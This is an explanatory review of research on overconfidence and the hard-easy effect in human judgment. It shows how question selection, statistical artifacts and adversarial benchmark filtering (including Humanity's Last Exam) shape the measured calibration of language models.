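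Two later studies that often come up in the same dispute were mainly about statistical error. Budescu, Wallsten and Au (1997) compared the results of a new experiment with a model of people who are perfectly calibrated except for random error in the numbers they report. They found clearly more overconfidence than the model predicted, so random error can't fully explain their data. This doesn't rule out selection, since misleading questions would also push a calibrated group's overconfidence above the model's prediction.

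Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999), in *Overconfidence*, ran three experiments with questions on eight topics, using methods meant to separate psychological effects from the statistical effects that imperfect judgment inevitably produces. Juslin and colleagues report that the hard-easy effect was no longer significant after a correction for one of these statistical effects, so this study is a problem for explanations of overconfidence based on difficulty.

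### Kahneman and Tversky's reply to Gigerenzer

Gigerenzer had presented overconfidence as one of several errors of judgment that disappear when researchers ask their questions properly. He was criticizing Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose research since the 1970s had made such errors famous. Kahneman and Tversky (1996) replied in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* that he had misdescribed their work and ignored evidence against his position.

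They conceded that picking difficult or surprising questions can produce spurious overconfidence, but argued that random sampling isn't enough to eliminate overconfidence. They pointed out that the experiments that found none had used relatively easy questions, while studies by Griffin and Tversky and by Varda Liberman had found a substantial amount with slightly harder random questions. They also objected that it is usually unclear what a random set of questions about geography, politics or baseball would be. Hoffrage's experiments with American cities later showed how much the result can depend on how that set is defined.

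Kahneman and Tversky also pointed to predictions about real events, where nobody picks the questions. Researchers had found overconfidence in economists' forecasts of recessions, physicians' diagnoses of pneumonia and bridge players' predictions of whether they would make their contracts. These cases are good evidence that overconfidence isn't confined to quizzes, but weaker evidence against the cue theory, which covers quick answers to factual questions in a familiar domain. A forecaster may also have learned from a period that differs from the one she is predicting.

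Kahneman and Tversky were closer to Gigerenzer on why people's confidence in single answers differs from their estimates of how many they got right. They explained the gap with a distinction they had long drawn between an inside view, in which people judge a case by its particulars, and an outside view, in which they treat it as one of many similar cases. For example, students and professors who know that their projects usually run late still expect the current one to finish on time. Kahneman and Tversky said that their only disagreement with Gigerenzer about the gap was whether single probabilities ought to be calibrated.

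Juslin and colleagues thought that overconfidence on hard random samples was not enough to show a general human bias, because the same reasoning could show a bias towards underconfidence from a series of easy tests. They proposed that researchers should have to find overconfidence at most levels of difficulty, and above all on sets where people get more than 75% right, since several statistical effects lower the overconfidence score on those sets. They found no study of two-option knowledge questions with representative sampling, accuracy above 75% and significant overconfidence.

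This is strong evidence against the trait hypothesis for questions of this kind. It doesn't refute Griffin and Tversky, who predicted overconfidence only on hard question sets.

### The review of 130 samples

By June 1998, enough studies existed for Juslin and colleagues to compare many samples at once. They included only two-option general knowledge questions with confidence rated from 50% to 100%, and excluded data in which an experimental treatment had a significant effect. This left 95 samples in which participants answered selected questions and 35 samples in which they answered representative ones. Griffin and Tversky's study was among the sources.

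Average confidence was 73% in both groups. Accuracy was 64% on the selected sets and 72% on the representative ones, so the overconfidence scores were +9 and +1 percentage points. As the cue theory predicts, selection affected accuracy but had no visible effect on confidence.

Large errors in opposite directions could cancel out and leave an average near zero, so the researchers also averaged the absolute values of the scores. That average was 10 points for selected sets and 3 for representative ones, so typical errors on random samples were also small.

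Difficulty could still explain the difference in overconfidence, because two thirds of the selected sets had accuracy below 70%, compared with one third of the representative sets. The researchers therefore compared the 12 representative sets below 70% with all 29 selected sets that matched one of them in accuracy to two decimal places. Average accuracy was 65% in both groups, but overconfidence was +10 points on the selected sets and +5 on the representative ones. The 95% confidence interval was ±2 points for each figure, so the intervals don't overlap.

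| Samples in the review | Number | Mean confidence | Correct | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All selected | 95 | 73% | 64% | +9 |
| All representative | 35 | 73% | 72% | +1 |
| Selected, matched for difficulty | 29 | about 75% | 65% | +10 |
| Representative, below 70% correct | 12 | about 70% | 65% | +5 |

The confidence figures in the last two rows are the sum of accuracy and overconfidence, and they help to explain the result. A test can be hard because people know little about the domain, or because the tester picked questions on which their knowledge misleads them. Suppose people's cues are right 65% of the time in one domain and 80% of the time in another, but the tester picks questions in the second domain that lower accuracy to 65%. If people have learned how reliable their cues are, they will be 65% confident in the first domain and 80% confident in the second, so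 only the second test will produce overconfidence, even though the two are equally difficult.

In the review, people's confidence was about 5 points lower on the hard random samples than on equally hard selected ones, so difficulty was not the only thing that affected it. People partly recognised that they knew less, but their confidence on the hard random samples was still 5 points too high.

In this comparison, random sampling roughly halved overconfidence at the same level of accuracy, which is the evidence Brenner and colleagues had said was missing. If anything, matching understates the effect of selection, because selection works partly by making tests harder and matching removes that part of the effect.

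The remaining 5 points are also evidence. The strict artifact hypothesis predicts zero, which is unlikely given an interval from about 3 to 7. These points also change the meaning of the overall average of +1, because the other 23 representative sets, on which people got about 76% right, must have averaged about −1. People were well calibrated on random samples partly because most of those samples happened to be moderately difficult. If the trend in the data extended to a random sample with only 50% correct, Juslin and colleagues would expect overconfidence of about 12 points, compared with 20 for a selected set. They attribute much of this trend to statistical effects rather than biased thinking.

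### How far to trust the matched comparison

The review's findings depend on how it classified the studies. It counted a question set as representative only if the original study explicitly reported defining a natural class and sampling from it at random. It counted all other sets as selected, including those from studies that didn't describe how they obtained their questions. Some of the "selected" sets may therefore have been close to random samples. Misclassifying them would make the two groups look more alike, so it can't explain the difference between them.

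Differences in content are a more serious concern. A representative set usually repeats one kind of question about one class of things, such as the populations of countries, while an ordinary quiz covers many subjects. People may find it easier to judge what they know when every question is of the same kind. The 1991 experiments give some reason to doubt this, because overconfidence reappeared when the researchers picked misleading questions about cities. But the review compares studies that differed in many ways, and its authors advise caution about drawing causal conclusions from it.

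Much of the representative data also came from researchers with a stake in the theory. Juslin's laboratory in Uppsala collected 17 of the 35 representative samples. Many of the Swedish selected samples came from another group, in Gothenburg. Juslin and colleagues checked whether nationality could explain the result and found significant differences between selected and representative sets among both Swedish and non-Swedish participants. But this check used all the samples. The comparison most relevant to Griffin and Tversky's objection has only 12 representative samples, too few to divide further by country, laboratory or topic.

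Matching on accuracy can also mislead, because some sets have low accuracy by bad luck. A random draw may happen to contain many pairs on which a good cue fails, which lowers accuracy and raises the overconfidence score by the same amount. Choosing the representative sets with the lowest accuracy favours such draws, so the hard representative sets look more overconfident than they should. This bias tends to reduce the difference that Juslin and colleagues found, and it means the remaining 5 points may be a slight overestimate. Juslin and colleagues expect the distortion to be very modest because each data point averages an entire sample of participants.

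Selection and difficulty therefore both affect measured overconfidence on two-option questions. The size of each effect is much less certain than its direction, because the size estimates are based on a dozen hard random samples.

### When confidence points to the wrong answers

The dispute so far has been about average confidence, but question selection can also worsen discrimination. *When Reality Is Out of Focus* (Koriat, 2018) brings together 16 experiments in which, on certain questions, people were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

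In 1975, Koriat had people guess the meanings of words in languages they didn't know, by matching a pair of opposites such as *tuun* and *luk* to "deep" and "shallow". They did better than chance, and the surer they were, the more often they were right. The next year he repeated the experiment and included word pairs chosen because people tend to match them wrongly. On those pairs, people were surer of their wrong answers than of their right ones.

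The same reversal appeared when people answered questions about general knowledge and geography (such as whether Toronto or Venice lies farther north), compared the lengths of lines, predicted other people's preferences, and tried to remember sentences. Confidence was higher for right answers on questions that most people got right, and higher for wrong answers on questions that most people got wrong. In one of the memory experiments, people read that a hungry python caught a mouse, and many later thought they had read that the python ate it. Two experiments with word lists showed the reversal even though accuracy on the misleading words was slightly above 50%.

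Koriat proposes that confidence follows how popular an answer is. People draw on much the same clues, so an answer that most clues support will be both the common choice and the one that feels certain. It is usually also correct, because people's knowledge fits the world they live in. When Koriat sampled questions evenly from 0% to 100% correct, confidence formed a U-shape, high both when nearly everyone was right and when nearly everyone was wrong.

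In 11 of the experiments, Koriat sorted the questions by participants' answers. This did not guarantee the result, because the sorting did not use confidence. The few people who chose the correct answer to a misleading question could have been just as sure as the majority.

A tester's choice of questions can greatly distort both the overconfidence score and AUROC. Suppose a person answers 100 randomly chosen questions. She has a strong cue on 50 of them, where she gives 90% confidence and gets 45 right, and a weak cue on the other 50, where she gives 60% confidence and gets 30 right. Her overconfidence score is zero and her AUROC is 0.70. A tester looking for surprising facts then selects the five strong-cue questions she got wrong and five weak-cue questions, three of which she got right. Her average confidence on these ten is still 75%, but her accuracy is only 30%, so her overconfidence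 score is +45. Her AUROC falls to 0.14, which means that someone who relied on her most confident answers would do worse than someone who picked answers at random.

Koriat partly reverses the argument for random sampling. He notes that accuracy is high on representative sets, for example 79.5% and 78.2% on two of his own with randomly drawn pairs of European countries, and that these sets contain few questions that most people get wrong. In his view, researchers who use such sets have mistaken a fact about ordinary questions for a general ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. This is a fair criticism of claims about how the mind works. But a random sample of questions from a particular domain still correctly shows how far to trust a person's confidence in that domain, provided that the questions she will actually face come from the same source.

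### Interval estimates and the present state of the debate

People are far more overconfident when they give a range for a number than when they choose between two options. Juslin and colleagues report that Klayman's group and their own both found in 1999 a profound difference between ranges and other formats. Question selection can't easily explain this difference, because a misleading fact is misleading in either format. Random sampling therefore removes much less of the overconfidence in ranges than of that in two-option answers.

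One traditional explanation is that people start from a best guess and don't move far enough away from it in either direction. Juslin's group found a modest bias of this kind, but attributed most of the difference between formats to the effect of random error on ranges. Making a range too narrow lowers its chance of containing the truth by more than making it equally too wide raises that chance. Suppose someone's estimates have normally distributed errors, and her 90% ranges should extend 1.645 standard deviations to either side. If half of her ranges extend 1.145 and the other half 2.145, their width is right on average. But the narrow ones contain the truth about 75% of the time and the wide ones about 97%, so overall her ranges contain it about 86% of the time instead of 90%.

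Opinion on two-option questions was divided through the 1990s. The psychologist Gideon Keren wrote in 1997 that enough studies had found overconfidence with carefully randomised questions, and Juslin and colleagues describe this as the majority view when they wrote their review. More recent authors give statistical explanations a larger role. Prims and Moore, in *Overconfidence over the lifespan* (2017), attribute the effects of difficulty on how people rate their own and others' performance to statistical noise and imperfect knowledge. Koriat writes that several experiments with representative questions strongly reduced or eliminated overconfidence. For random samples from hard domains, it is more accurate to say that overconfidence was strongly reduced.

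## How imprecise confidence produces overconfidence on hard tests

People still showed some overconfidence on hard random samples of questions, and Juslin and colleagues attribute much of it to statistical effects that can occur without a bias towards certainty. A judge whose confidence is right on average, but imprecise from one question to the next, can look overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. This can happen in three ways, some more relevant to language models than others.

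### Errors at the ends of the scale

On a two-option question, the confidence scale runs from 50% to 100%, which limits the overconfidence score. If people get half the answers right, even the lowest confidence allowed gives a score of zero, so they can't appear underconfident. If they get every answer right, they can't appear overconfident.

Suppose a judge's private confidence is accurate, but the number she writes down is 10 points too high half the time and 10 points too low the other half. On a test where she is purely guessing, her private confidence is 50%. Half of her reports are 60%, and the rest are 50% instead of 40% because the scale stops at 50%. Her average report is 55%, so her overconfidence score is +5. On a test where she knows every answer, half of her reports are 90% and the rest are 100%, so her score is −5. If her private confidence is 75%, the errors cancel out and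 her score is zero.

Juslin and colleagues estimated the size of this effect from almost 40,000 answers collected in their laboratory. Their model starts with an accurate private confidence, adds random error, and cuts off the result at the ends of the scale. The best-fitting error had a standard deviation of about 14 points. By itself, an error of that size would produce an overconfidence score of +6 on a test where 50% of answers were correct and −6 on one where all were correct.

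Such errors may also explain why the Konstanz students were right more than half of the time on answers they marked 50%, which were supposedly guesses. Their private confidence couldn't be lower than 50%, but they could report less confidence than they felt, so the answers marked 50% include some about which they felt surer. Similarly, the answers marked 100% include some about which they felt less sure.

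### Accuracy on both sides of the comparison

The hard-easy effect relates the overconfidence score to accuracy, which is part of the score, so any chance error in accuracy affects both. Bad luck that lowers accuracy by 5 points raises the score by 5 points. Juslin and colleagues call this "linear dependency."

They illustrate this with four sets of answers for which confidence and long-run accuracy are both 75%. Luck raises observed accuracy to 80% in two of the sets and lowers it to 70% in the other two. Confidence stays at 75%, so the overconfidence scores (confidence minus observed accuracy) are −5, −5, +5 and +5 percentage points. The correlation between observed accuracy and overconfidence is −1, even though the sets were equally hard and the judge was calibrated on all of them.

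Part of this luck comes from which questions are drawn. Giving the same questions to more people doesn't remove that part, because people tend to rely on similar cues.

Klayman, Soll and their colleagues devised a simple remedy in *Overconfidence*. They split the questions into two sets and used one to estimate difficulty and the other to measure overconfidence. Bad luck in the first set then doesn't affect the overconfidence measured in the second.

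### Confidence that is only loosely tied to accuracy

When two quantities are imperfectly correlated, cases that are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other. This regression to the mean can produce a hard-easy effect even without scale limits or luck in measuring accuracy.

Suppose a judge answers 100 hard questions, each with a 60% chance of being right, and 100 easy ones, each with a 90% chance. She knows these chances but mistakes one kind of question for the other a quarter of the time. She therefore states 60% confidence on 75 of the hard questions and 90% on the other 25. Her average confidence on the hard questions is 67.5%, so she is overconfident by 7.5 percentage points. On the easy questions, her average confidence is 82.5%, so she is underconfident by the same amount. Across all 200 questions, her average confidence and accuracy are both 75%.

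The same answers can also be grouped by her stated confidence. Of the 100 answers she gave with 90% confidence, 75 were to easy questions and 25 to hard ones, so about 82.5% were right. She looks overconfident when she is very sure, although she looked underconfident on the easy questions. Of the answers she gave with 60% confidence, 67.5% were right.

Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, used this pattern to reconcile conflicting findings from two areas of research. Psychologists studying how people revise their opinions had looked at people's estimates as a function of the objective probability and generally found them too cautious. Calibration researchers had looked at the share of correct answers as a function of stated confidence and found overconfidence. Erev and colleagues reanalysed three studies and found both results in the same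 data. They also reproduced the pattern with a model that adds random error to people's true judgments.

Brenner and colleagues point out that mean confidence minus overall accuracy is the same however a researcher sorts the answers. In the example, it is zero with either sorting. Regression therefore doesn't explain overconfidence across a full range of questions, but it does explain why a judge with no overall bias scores +7.5 when asked only the hard ones.

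Some of the imprecision in confidence comes from measurement error and would average out with more data. But a person may also be persistently too sure about one topic and not sure enough about another. Juslin and colleagues regard this as a more genuine effect, because it would recur if the test were repeated.

### The corrected slope in people

To find out how much of the human hard-easy effect these problems explain, Juslin and colleagues corrected the data from 17 random samples from their own laboratory. Before correction, the slope of the overconfidence score on accuracy was −0.63, so overconfidence rose 6.3 points for each 10-point drop in accuracy. Errors at the ends of the scale should produce a slope of −0.22 by themselves, and removing them left −0.41. Splitting the questions into two sets instead gave a slope of −0.42.

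With both corrections, the slope was −0.20 and no longer significantly different from zero. Accuracy explained 51% of the variation in the scores before correction and 6% afterwards. The corrected line predicts overconfidence of only 3 points on a test where 50% of the answers are correct.

These results are less conclusive than they look, because the 95% confidence interval for the final slope, −0.47 to +0.07, is compatible with a fairly strong effect as well as with none. Juslin and colleagues also warn that each correction relies on assumptions and that errors may accumulate when one correction follows another.

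Splitting the questions can also overcorrect. Accuracy on half of the questions is a noisy measure of difficulty, and that noise flattens the slope. For example, if chance accounted for a third of the variation in that measure, a true slope of −0.60 would appear as −0.40.

Juslin and colleagues also tested whether overconfidence varied with average confidence, which chance affects less than it affects accuracy. Across all 130 samples in their review, they found no reliable slope for either selected or random questions. Overconfidence stayed close to zero on random questions at every level of average confidence. On selected questions, people were overconfident, by a similar amount at each level. This supports the idea that selection has its own effect, but it doesn't show that people adjust fully to difficulty. Sorting by confidence can give a different result from sorting by difficulty, as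 in the example with 200 questions.

### When the hard-easy effect must appear

Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, worked out exactly when the effect appears. Let d be the proportion of correct answers on a test and f the average confidence, so that the overconfidence score is f − d. There is a hard-easy effect if d and f − d have a negative covariance across tests, meaning that the score tends to be lower where accuracy is higher. This covariance splits into two parts:

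cov(d, f − d) = cov(d, f) − var(d).

The first part is the correlation between accuracy and confidence multiplied by both of their standard deviations across tests, written sd(d) and sd(f). The second part is sd(d) squared. Taking out the factor they share gives

sd(d) × [corr(d, f) × sd(f) − sd(d)]. As long as accuracy varies at all, sd(d) is positive, so the sign depends on the part in square brackets. The effect appears if and only if

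sd(f) × corr(d, f) < sd(d).

The effect is certain to appear if average confidence varies less across tests than accuracy does, because a correlation can't exceed 1. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points for accuracy and 6 points for average confidence, and the correlation between them is 0.8. Multiplying the correlation by the standard deviation of confidence gives 4.8 points, which is less than the 10 points for accuracy. At that correlation, the effect would disappear only if the standard deviation of confidence were at least 12.5 points.

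Dividing the covariance by var(d) gives the slope of the overconfidence score on accuracy. This equals b − 1, where b is the slope of confidence on accuracy in the insensitivity hypothesis (stated confidence = a + b × accuracy). The score's slope is therefore negative exactly when b is below 1, so explaining one by the other would be circular. Merkle calls insensitivity to difficulty more of an effect than an explanation because it doesn't identify the process that keeps confidence from changing enough.

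Very bad judges always show the effect. If a student finishes a 45-minute experiment in three minutes by answering at random, her confidence doesn't correlate with her accuracy, so the left side of the condition is zero.

Even a judge who is calibrated on every question shows this pattern. Suppose she takes many ten-question tests, is 80% sure of each answer and has an 80% chance of being right each time. Her overconfidence score is +20 on a test where she gets six right and −20 on one where she gets all ten right. She appears overconfident on the tests where she was unlucky, and a researcher who judges difficulty by accuracy will call those tests hard.

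Merkle extended this result to judges whose private confidence is accurate but whose reports contain random error. The effect appears if the variance of the error is smaller than the average of t × (1 − t), where t is the private confidence on each question. If private confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, this average is 0.167. Estimates of the error variance from human data are between 0.015 and 0.03, far too small to remove the effect. Merkle also simulated 353,495 data sets from 50-question tests. The effect was absent from only 146, and in all of these the judge was nearly certain about almost every question.

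Merkle concludes that the effect can't distinguish good judges from bad ones or support one theory of confidence over another. That is true of the effect's presence, but its size can still be informative. In the simulations, every test in a data set drew on the same mix of questions, so tests differed in difficulty only by chance. These chance differences shrink relative to any real ones as tests get longer.

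### Chance error on long and short benchmarks

If the questions are independent, the standard error of accuracy on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the long-run proportion correct. It is largest when p is 50%. The table also gives the slope for a hypothetical judge who knows her exact chance of success, which is the same for every question within a test and varies across tests with a mean of 75% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

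| Questions per test | Largest standard error of accuracy | Slope for the calibrated judge |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 points | −0.64 |
| 50 | 7.1 points | −0.26 |
| 86 | 5.4 points | −0.17 |
| 3,000 | 0.9 points | −0.01 |

With 50 questions, a typical length for a human quiz, chance alone can make a perfect judge look noticeably insensitive. With 3,000 questions, this problem almost disappears. The true-or-false trivia set used by Michael and colleagues had 3,270 questions, of which 2,503 remained after cleaning, so accuracy measured on it has a standard error of at most 1 percentage point. A 10-point gap between confidence and accuracy would be far too large for chance to explain.

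With only 86 questions in the law-school logic set, luck could account for a moderate gap between confidence and accuracy, since two standard errors is about 11 points in either direction. The true uncertainty may be larger, because the questions come in groups that share a premise, and an error in interpreting the premise may make every answer in the group wrong.

A long benchmark also loses its advantage if researchers use a model's own answers to sort the questions into hard and easy. In the extreme case, if they called every question the model got wrong "hard", accuracy on the hard questions would be zero by definition, and any judge would look overconfident on them.

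In *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, Dorst (2023) shows how much sorting by results can mislead, even in less extreme cases. He simulated a judge who predicts coin tosses and always knows the exact bias of each coin. Her average confidence was 72.7% on sets of tosses where she happened to get 60% right, and 77% on sets where she got 90% right. Her confidence changed much less than her accuracy because she couldn't have known which sets she would be lucky on.

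Dorst then asked 200 US residents to compare the populations of randomly paired cities from the 20 largest in America. Their average confidence was 79.8%, and they got 68.0% right. When he grouped the questions by how many people had answered them correctly, participants were 75.1% confident and 45.2% correct on the hard ones, an overconfidence score of +30. On the easy ones they were 84.7% confident and 92.1% correct. The participants departed further from calibration than a perfect judge would, but part of the +30 comes from sorting the questions this way.

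Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring difficulty independently. With a language model, they can split the questions as Klayman's group did, or choose a task where they can calculate the chance of success. Michael and colleagues used such a task, asking models to predict a person's age at death and say how likely the guess was to be within a certain number of years. They took the true probability from official life tables, which removes luck from the measure of accuracy, and still found a hard-easy effect.

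### Scale limits and insensitivity in language models

The confidence scale for a language model depends on the format of the question. If a model gives a probability for every option and the researcher uses the highest as its confidence, that confidence can't fall below 50% with two options or 20% with five. A model with no information about which of five answers is right should give each 20%. If it gives one of them 24% and the others 19%, its confidence is 4 points too high. Any other uneven split would also raise its confidence above 20%.

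These limits can't explain the largest gaps. When the models had to guess an age at death to within one year, their confidence was about 25 points too high on a scale that started at zero. If their reports contained as much random error as the reports of Juslin's participants, the lower limit would account for only a few of those points.

Insensitivity to real differences in difficulty remains, and there is also evidence for it from other tasks. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave models a graduate economics exam, with and without irrelevant information added to the problems, and had them rate each problem's difficulty. The models could identify the hardest problems, but their ratings of the rest had little relation to how often they succeeded. The irrelevant information hurt performance most on problems that the models considered easy. A difficulty rating isn't a stated probability, but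 a model that can't tell which problems it will fail is unlikely to lower its confidence on those problems.

By Merkle's formula, b equals corr(d, f) × sd(f) / sd(d), so b can be low for two reasons. First, confidence may follow difficulty closely but vary too little, for example if a model says 70% when its chance is 60% and 80% when its chance is 90%. A user who knows this pattern can correct it by rescaling the confidence values. Second, confidence may be only weakly related to difficulty, in which case rescaling cannot recover the missing information.

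Both problems can occur in the same model, but the correlation is much weaker in some models than in others. In the age-at-death test, the average correlation between stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94 for the five models marketed as reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six.

### Whether insensitivity is an artifact or a defect

Michael and colleagues describe the hard-easy effect both as a by-product of regression to the mean and as models' failure to lower their confidence enough. Good arguments support both descriptions.

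The argument against calling it a defect is that a judge can use only the information she has. Moore and Healy make this point with a student who has just taken a quiz and doesn't yet know her score. She had an expectation beforehand, and the quiz has left her with an impression of how she did. If the impression is imprecise, her best estimate lies between the two:

estimated score = α × expected score + (1 − α) × impression,

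where α is between 0 and 1 and is larger when the impression is less reliable. Suppose she expected 5 out of 10, α is 0.4, and the quiz was so hard that she scored 2. If her impression is correct on average, her average estimate will be 3.2. She overestimates her score by 1.2 points, but relying on the impression alone would make her less accurate over many quizzes. Moore and Healy don't think that people follow this formula exactly, only that their estimates usually fall between what they expected and what the evidence suggests.

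Dorst argues from similar reasoning that researchers should compare people with a rational judge taking the same test, not with perfect calibration. Juslin and colleagues add that the usual psychological explanations of overconfidence don't fit a pattern that reverses on easy tests. If people are too sure because they look only for evidence that supports their answer, it is hard to see why they would look for evidence against it when the test is easy.

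The argument for calling this overconfidence a defect is that someone who relies on a model for hard questions gets confidence estimates that are too high, and it doesn't help her that the model would have been too cautious on easier questions. Michael and colleagues similarly write that users can't trust models that don't reliably report their limitations.

The missing-information defence also doesn't cover every case. In the age-at-death test, the prompt stated whether the guess had to be within one year or within twenty, so the models could tell how demanding each question was. Some models still adjusted their confidence far too little, while others adjusted quite well on the same questions, so the difference must come from the models rather than the test.

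Chance errors and sorting questions by results are artifacts, because they would make even a perfect judge look biased. Insensitivity to difficulty is a defect if the judge could have recognised that a question was hard, and an ordinary limit of knowledge if nothing in the question revealed it.

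## How benchmark questions are chosen and what that does to measured confidence

People who build language model benchmarks rarely draw questions at random from a defined reference class. They want tests that the best models can't already pass, and some of the best-known benchmarks contain only questions that at least one model got wrong. If a quiz writer's preference for surprising facts can make people look overconfident, this more deliberate selection could have a much larger effect on the overconfidence measured in models.

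### Where the questions come from

Many benchmarks reuse human exams. MMLU, for example, is a multiple-choice test drawn largely from practice exams. Examiners write wrong options that mislead students who half know the material, which raises the students' overconfidence scores. These options raise a model's score only if they mislead the model too. Old exam questions and their answers may also appear in a model's training text, which raises its accuracy and lowers its overconfidence score. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports that the leading models now get more than 90% of MMLU right. A model with that accuracy can't be overconfident by more than 10 points on MMLU, even if it claims certainty every time.

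Other benchmarks use new questions commissioned from experts, who tend to write about what they know best. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 such questions released in 2025, includes one about how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Questions like this resemble a random sample from a hard domain. They increase measured overconfidence if the model's confidence doesn't fall enough as questions get harder, and otherwise don't affect it.

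Trick questions raise measured overconfidence more strongly, as they do with people, but a question that misleads a person may not mislead a model. The benchmark *GRACE* (2025) compares the calibration of models with that of experienced trivia players. The players were best at literature, which was the weakest or second-weakest category for every model.

In adversarial filtering, a tester keeps a question only if one or more models answered it wrongly, whether or not anyone can see why. This should raise measured overconfidence most for the models used for the filtering.

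Benchmark developers also remove questions, or retire whole benchmarks, once models find them too easy. This raises the overconfidence score of any model that answered the discarded questions correctly, unless its average confidence falls as much as its accuracy. A model with an overconfidence score near zero on last year's benchmark can therefore look overconfident on this year's, even if the model hasn't changed.

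### A worked example of filtering

Suppose a model states 90% confidence on each of 1,000 questions and gets 900 right, so it is calibrated. It always misses 80 of the questions, perhaps because it has learned something false. It has about a 98% chance of getting each of the other 920 right, and it misses 20 of those through bad luck.

A tester keeps only the 100 questions that the model missed and asks them again. The model misses 80 of them again and gets nearly all of the other 20 right. Its accuracy is now about 20% and its confidence is still 90%, so its overconfidence score is about +70 points.

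If all 100 misses had been bad luck, the model would have had a 90% chance of answering each question correctly. It would get about 90 of the 100 right the second time, and its overconfidence score would stay at zero. Filtering therefore creates measured overconfidence only from errors that recur. This assumes the tester asks the questions again, because counting the original wrong answers would mean selecting questions by their results.

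Suppose a second model, which also reports 90% confidence in every answer, takes the filtered test. It gets 900 of the original questions right and has 80 persistent misses. If its misses are unrelated to the first model's, it gets about 90% of the kept questions right and remains calibrated. If half of its persistent misses are also persistent misses of the first model, it gets about 58% right.

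| Model tested on the 100 kept questions | Accuracy | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering model, with 80 persistent misses | about 20% | +70 |
| Second model, sharing half of its persistent misses | about 58% | +32 |
| Second model, with independent errors | about 90% | 0 |
| Filtering model, if all its misses had been chance | about 90% | 0 |

A short formula covers all four rows. Let e_A be the filtering model's chance of error on a question and e_B the tested model's chance, and assume that luck on one attempt doesn't carry over to the next. The tested model's error rate on the kept questions is then the average of e_A × e_B divided by the average of e_A. Compared with the full set,

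fall in the tested model's accuracy = cov(e_A, e_B) / mean(e_A),

where the covariance is taken across all the original questions. When the filtering model takes its own test, the covariance becomes the variance of e_A, which is 0.0704 in the example. Dividing by the mean error of 0.1 gives a fall of 70 points. For another model whose chance of error varies equally from question to question, the covariance can't be larger than that, and it is smaller to the extent that the two models fail on different questions. The damage should therefore be greatest for the filtering models, smaller for models that share some of their errors, and absent for models whose errors are unrelated.

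The example also depends on the model giving 90% confidence every time. If it instead gave 0% on the 80 questions it always misses and 98% on the rest, its average confidence over the 1,000 questions would still be 90%, but its confidence on the filtered set would drop to about 20%, the same as its accuracy. Filtering can't make a model look overconfident if its confidence matches its real chance of success on each question, but it does reveal miscalibration in models that are calibrated only on average.

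### Whether filtered tests treat models alike

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested both halves of this prediction for accuracy in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, using 18 language models and four existing datasets. In two of the datasets, models judge whether one sentence follows from another, and in the other two they answer multiple-choice questions about everyday situations.

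Their filter, AFLite, uses a chosen model's internal representation of each question. The researchers trained many simple classifiers on these representations, using a different random part of the training data for each. They discarded the test questions that most of the classifiers got right, and repeated the process until it removed few more questions. They then gave the remaining questions to separately trained versions of all 18 models.

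Stronger filters generally lowered accuracy for all models. On MNLI, one of the sentence datasets, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After the researchers filtered it with one of the strongest models, no model scored above 45%. Guessing among the three labels gives about 33%. If the models' errors had been independent, the other 17 models would have stayed near their original scores.

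Filtering also lowered the filtering model's score more than the others'. A model usually fell several places in the ranking when the researchers had filtered the test with the same underlying model. The weakest models had no room to fall, and no model rose. Rankings also changed a good deal with the choice of filter, partly because strong filters left all the scores on the sentence datasets in a narrow range just above chance.

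Phang and colleagues found a similar pattern in questions that people had written to fool a particular model. In the last two of three rounds of one such dataset, ANLI, the writers targeted a model called RoBERTa-Large. A newly trained version of it scored markedly below chance on those rounds, which guessing can't explain over so many questions. The writers had found errors that survived retraining, like the 80 persistent misses in the example. This evidence is weaker than that from the filtering experiments because it comes from only two such datasets.

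None of these models stated a confidence, and all were tiny by current standards, so the results show only the fall in accuracy. Lower accuracy produces overconfidence if confidence doesn't fall with it. *GRACE* provides some evidence that more recent models share their errors too, since all six models it tested were best and worst calibrated on similar questions. If so, a test filtered against a few models is likely to inflate the measured overconfidence of many others.

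Phang and colleagues advise against measuring the difficulty of a filtered dataset with the models used to filter it. The first published results for HLE came mostly from models used to filter its questions.

### How Humanity's Last Exam rejected questions

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built HLE because older academic tests had become too easy for models. They offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and nearly 1,000 experts contributed.

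*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) required experts to try each question on several leading models before submitting it. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview for questions without images. If the answer was a word, number or phrase, every model had to get it wrong. Multiple-choice questions, about a quarter of the final set, passed if the models did worse on average than random guessing. When a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to change the question, for example by adding answer options.

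Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions stumped the models. Reviewers with graduate degrees cut these to 6,000 candidates, from which the organisers and expert reviewers chose the final questions, keeping some of them private. They later removed questions whose answers were easy to find online, which they identified by looking for questions that a model answered correctly with web search but incorrectly without it. This slightly offset the earlier selection of questions that models got wrong, because it removed questions that a model without search had missed.

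The benchmark measures calibration with a root-mean-square (RMS) error. It squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band of confidence, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more than they do in the ECE. Like the ECE, it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports average confidence, which shows the direction when compared with accuracy. OpenAI's o1 averaged 93% confidence but answered only 8.0% of questions correctly, an overconfidence score of +85.

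The model's published calibration error is 83, slightly below its overconfidence score, but an RMS error computed on the same answers shouldn't be smaller than that score. The same small mismatch occurs for the three other models that Han and colleagues tested, so the figures are best read as accurate to within a few points.

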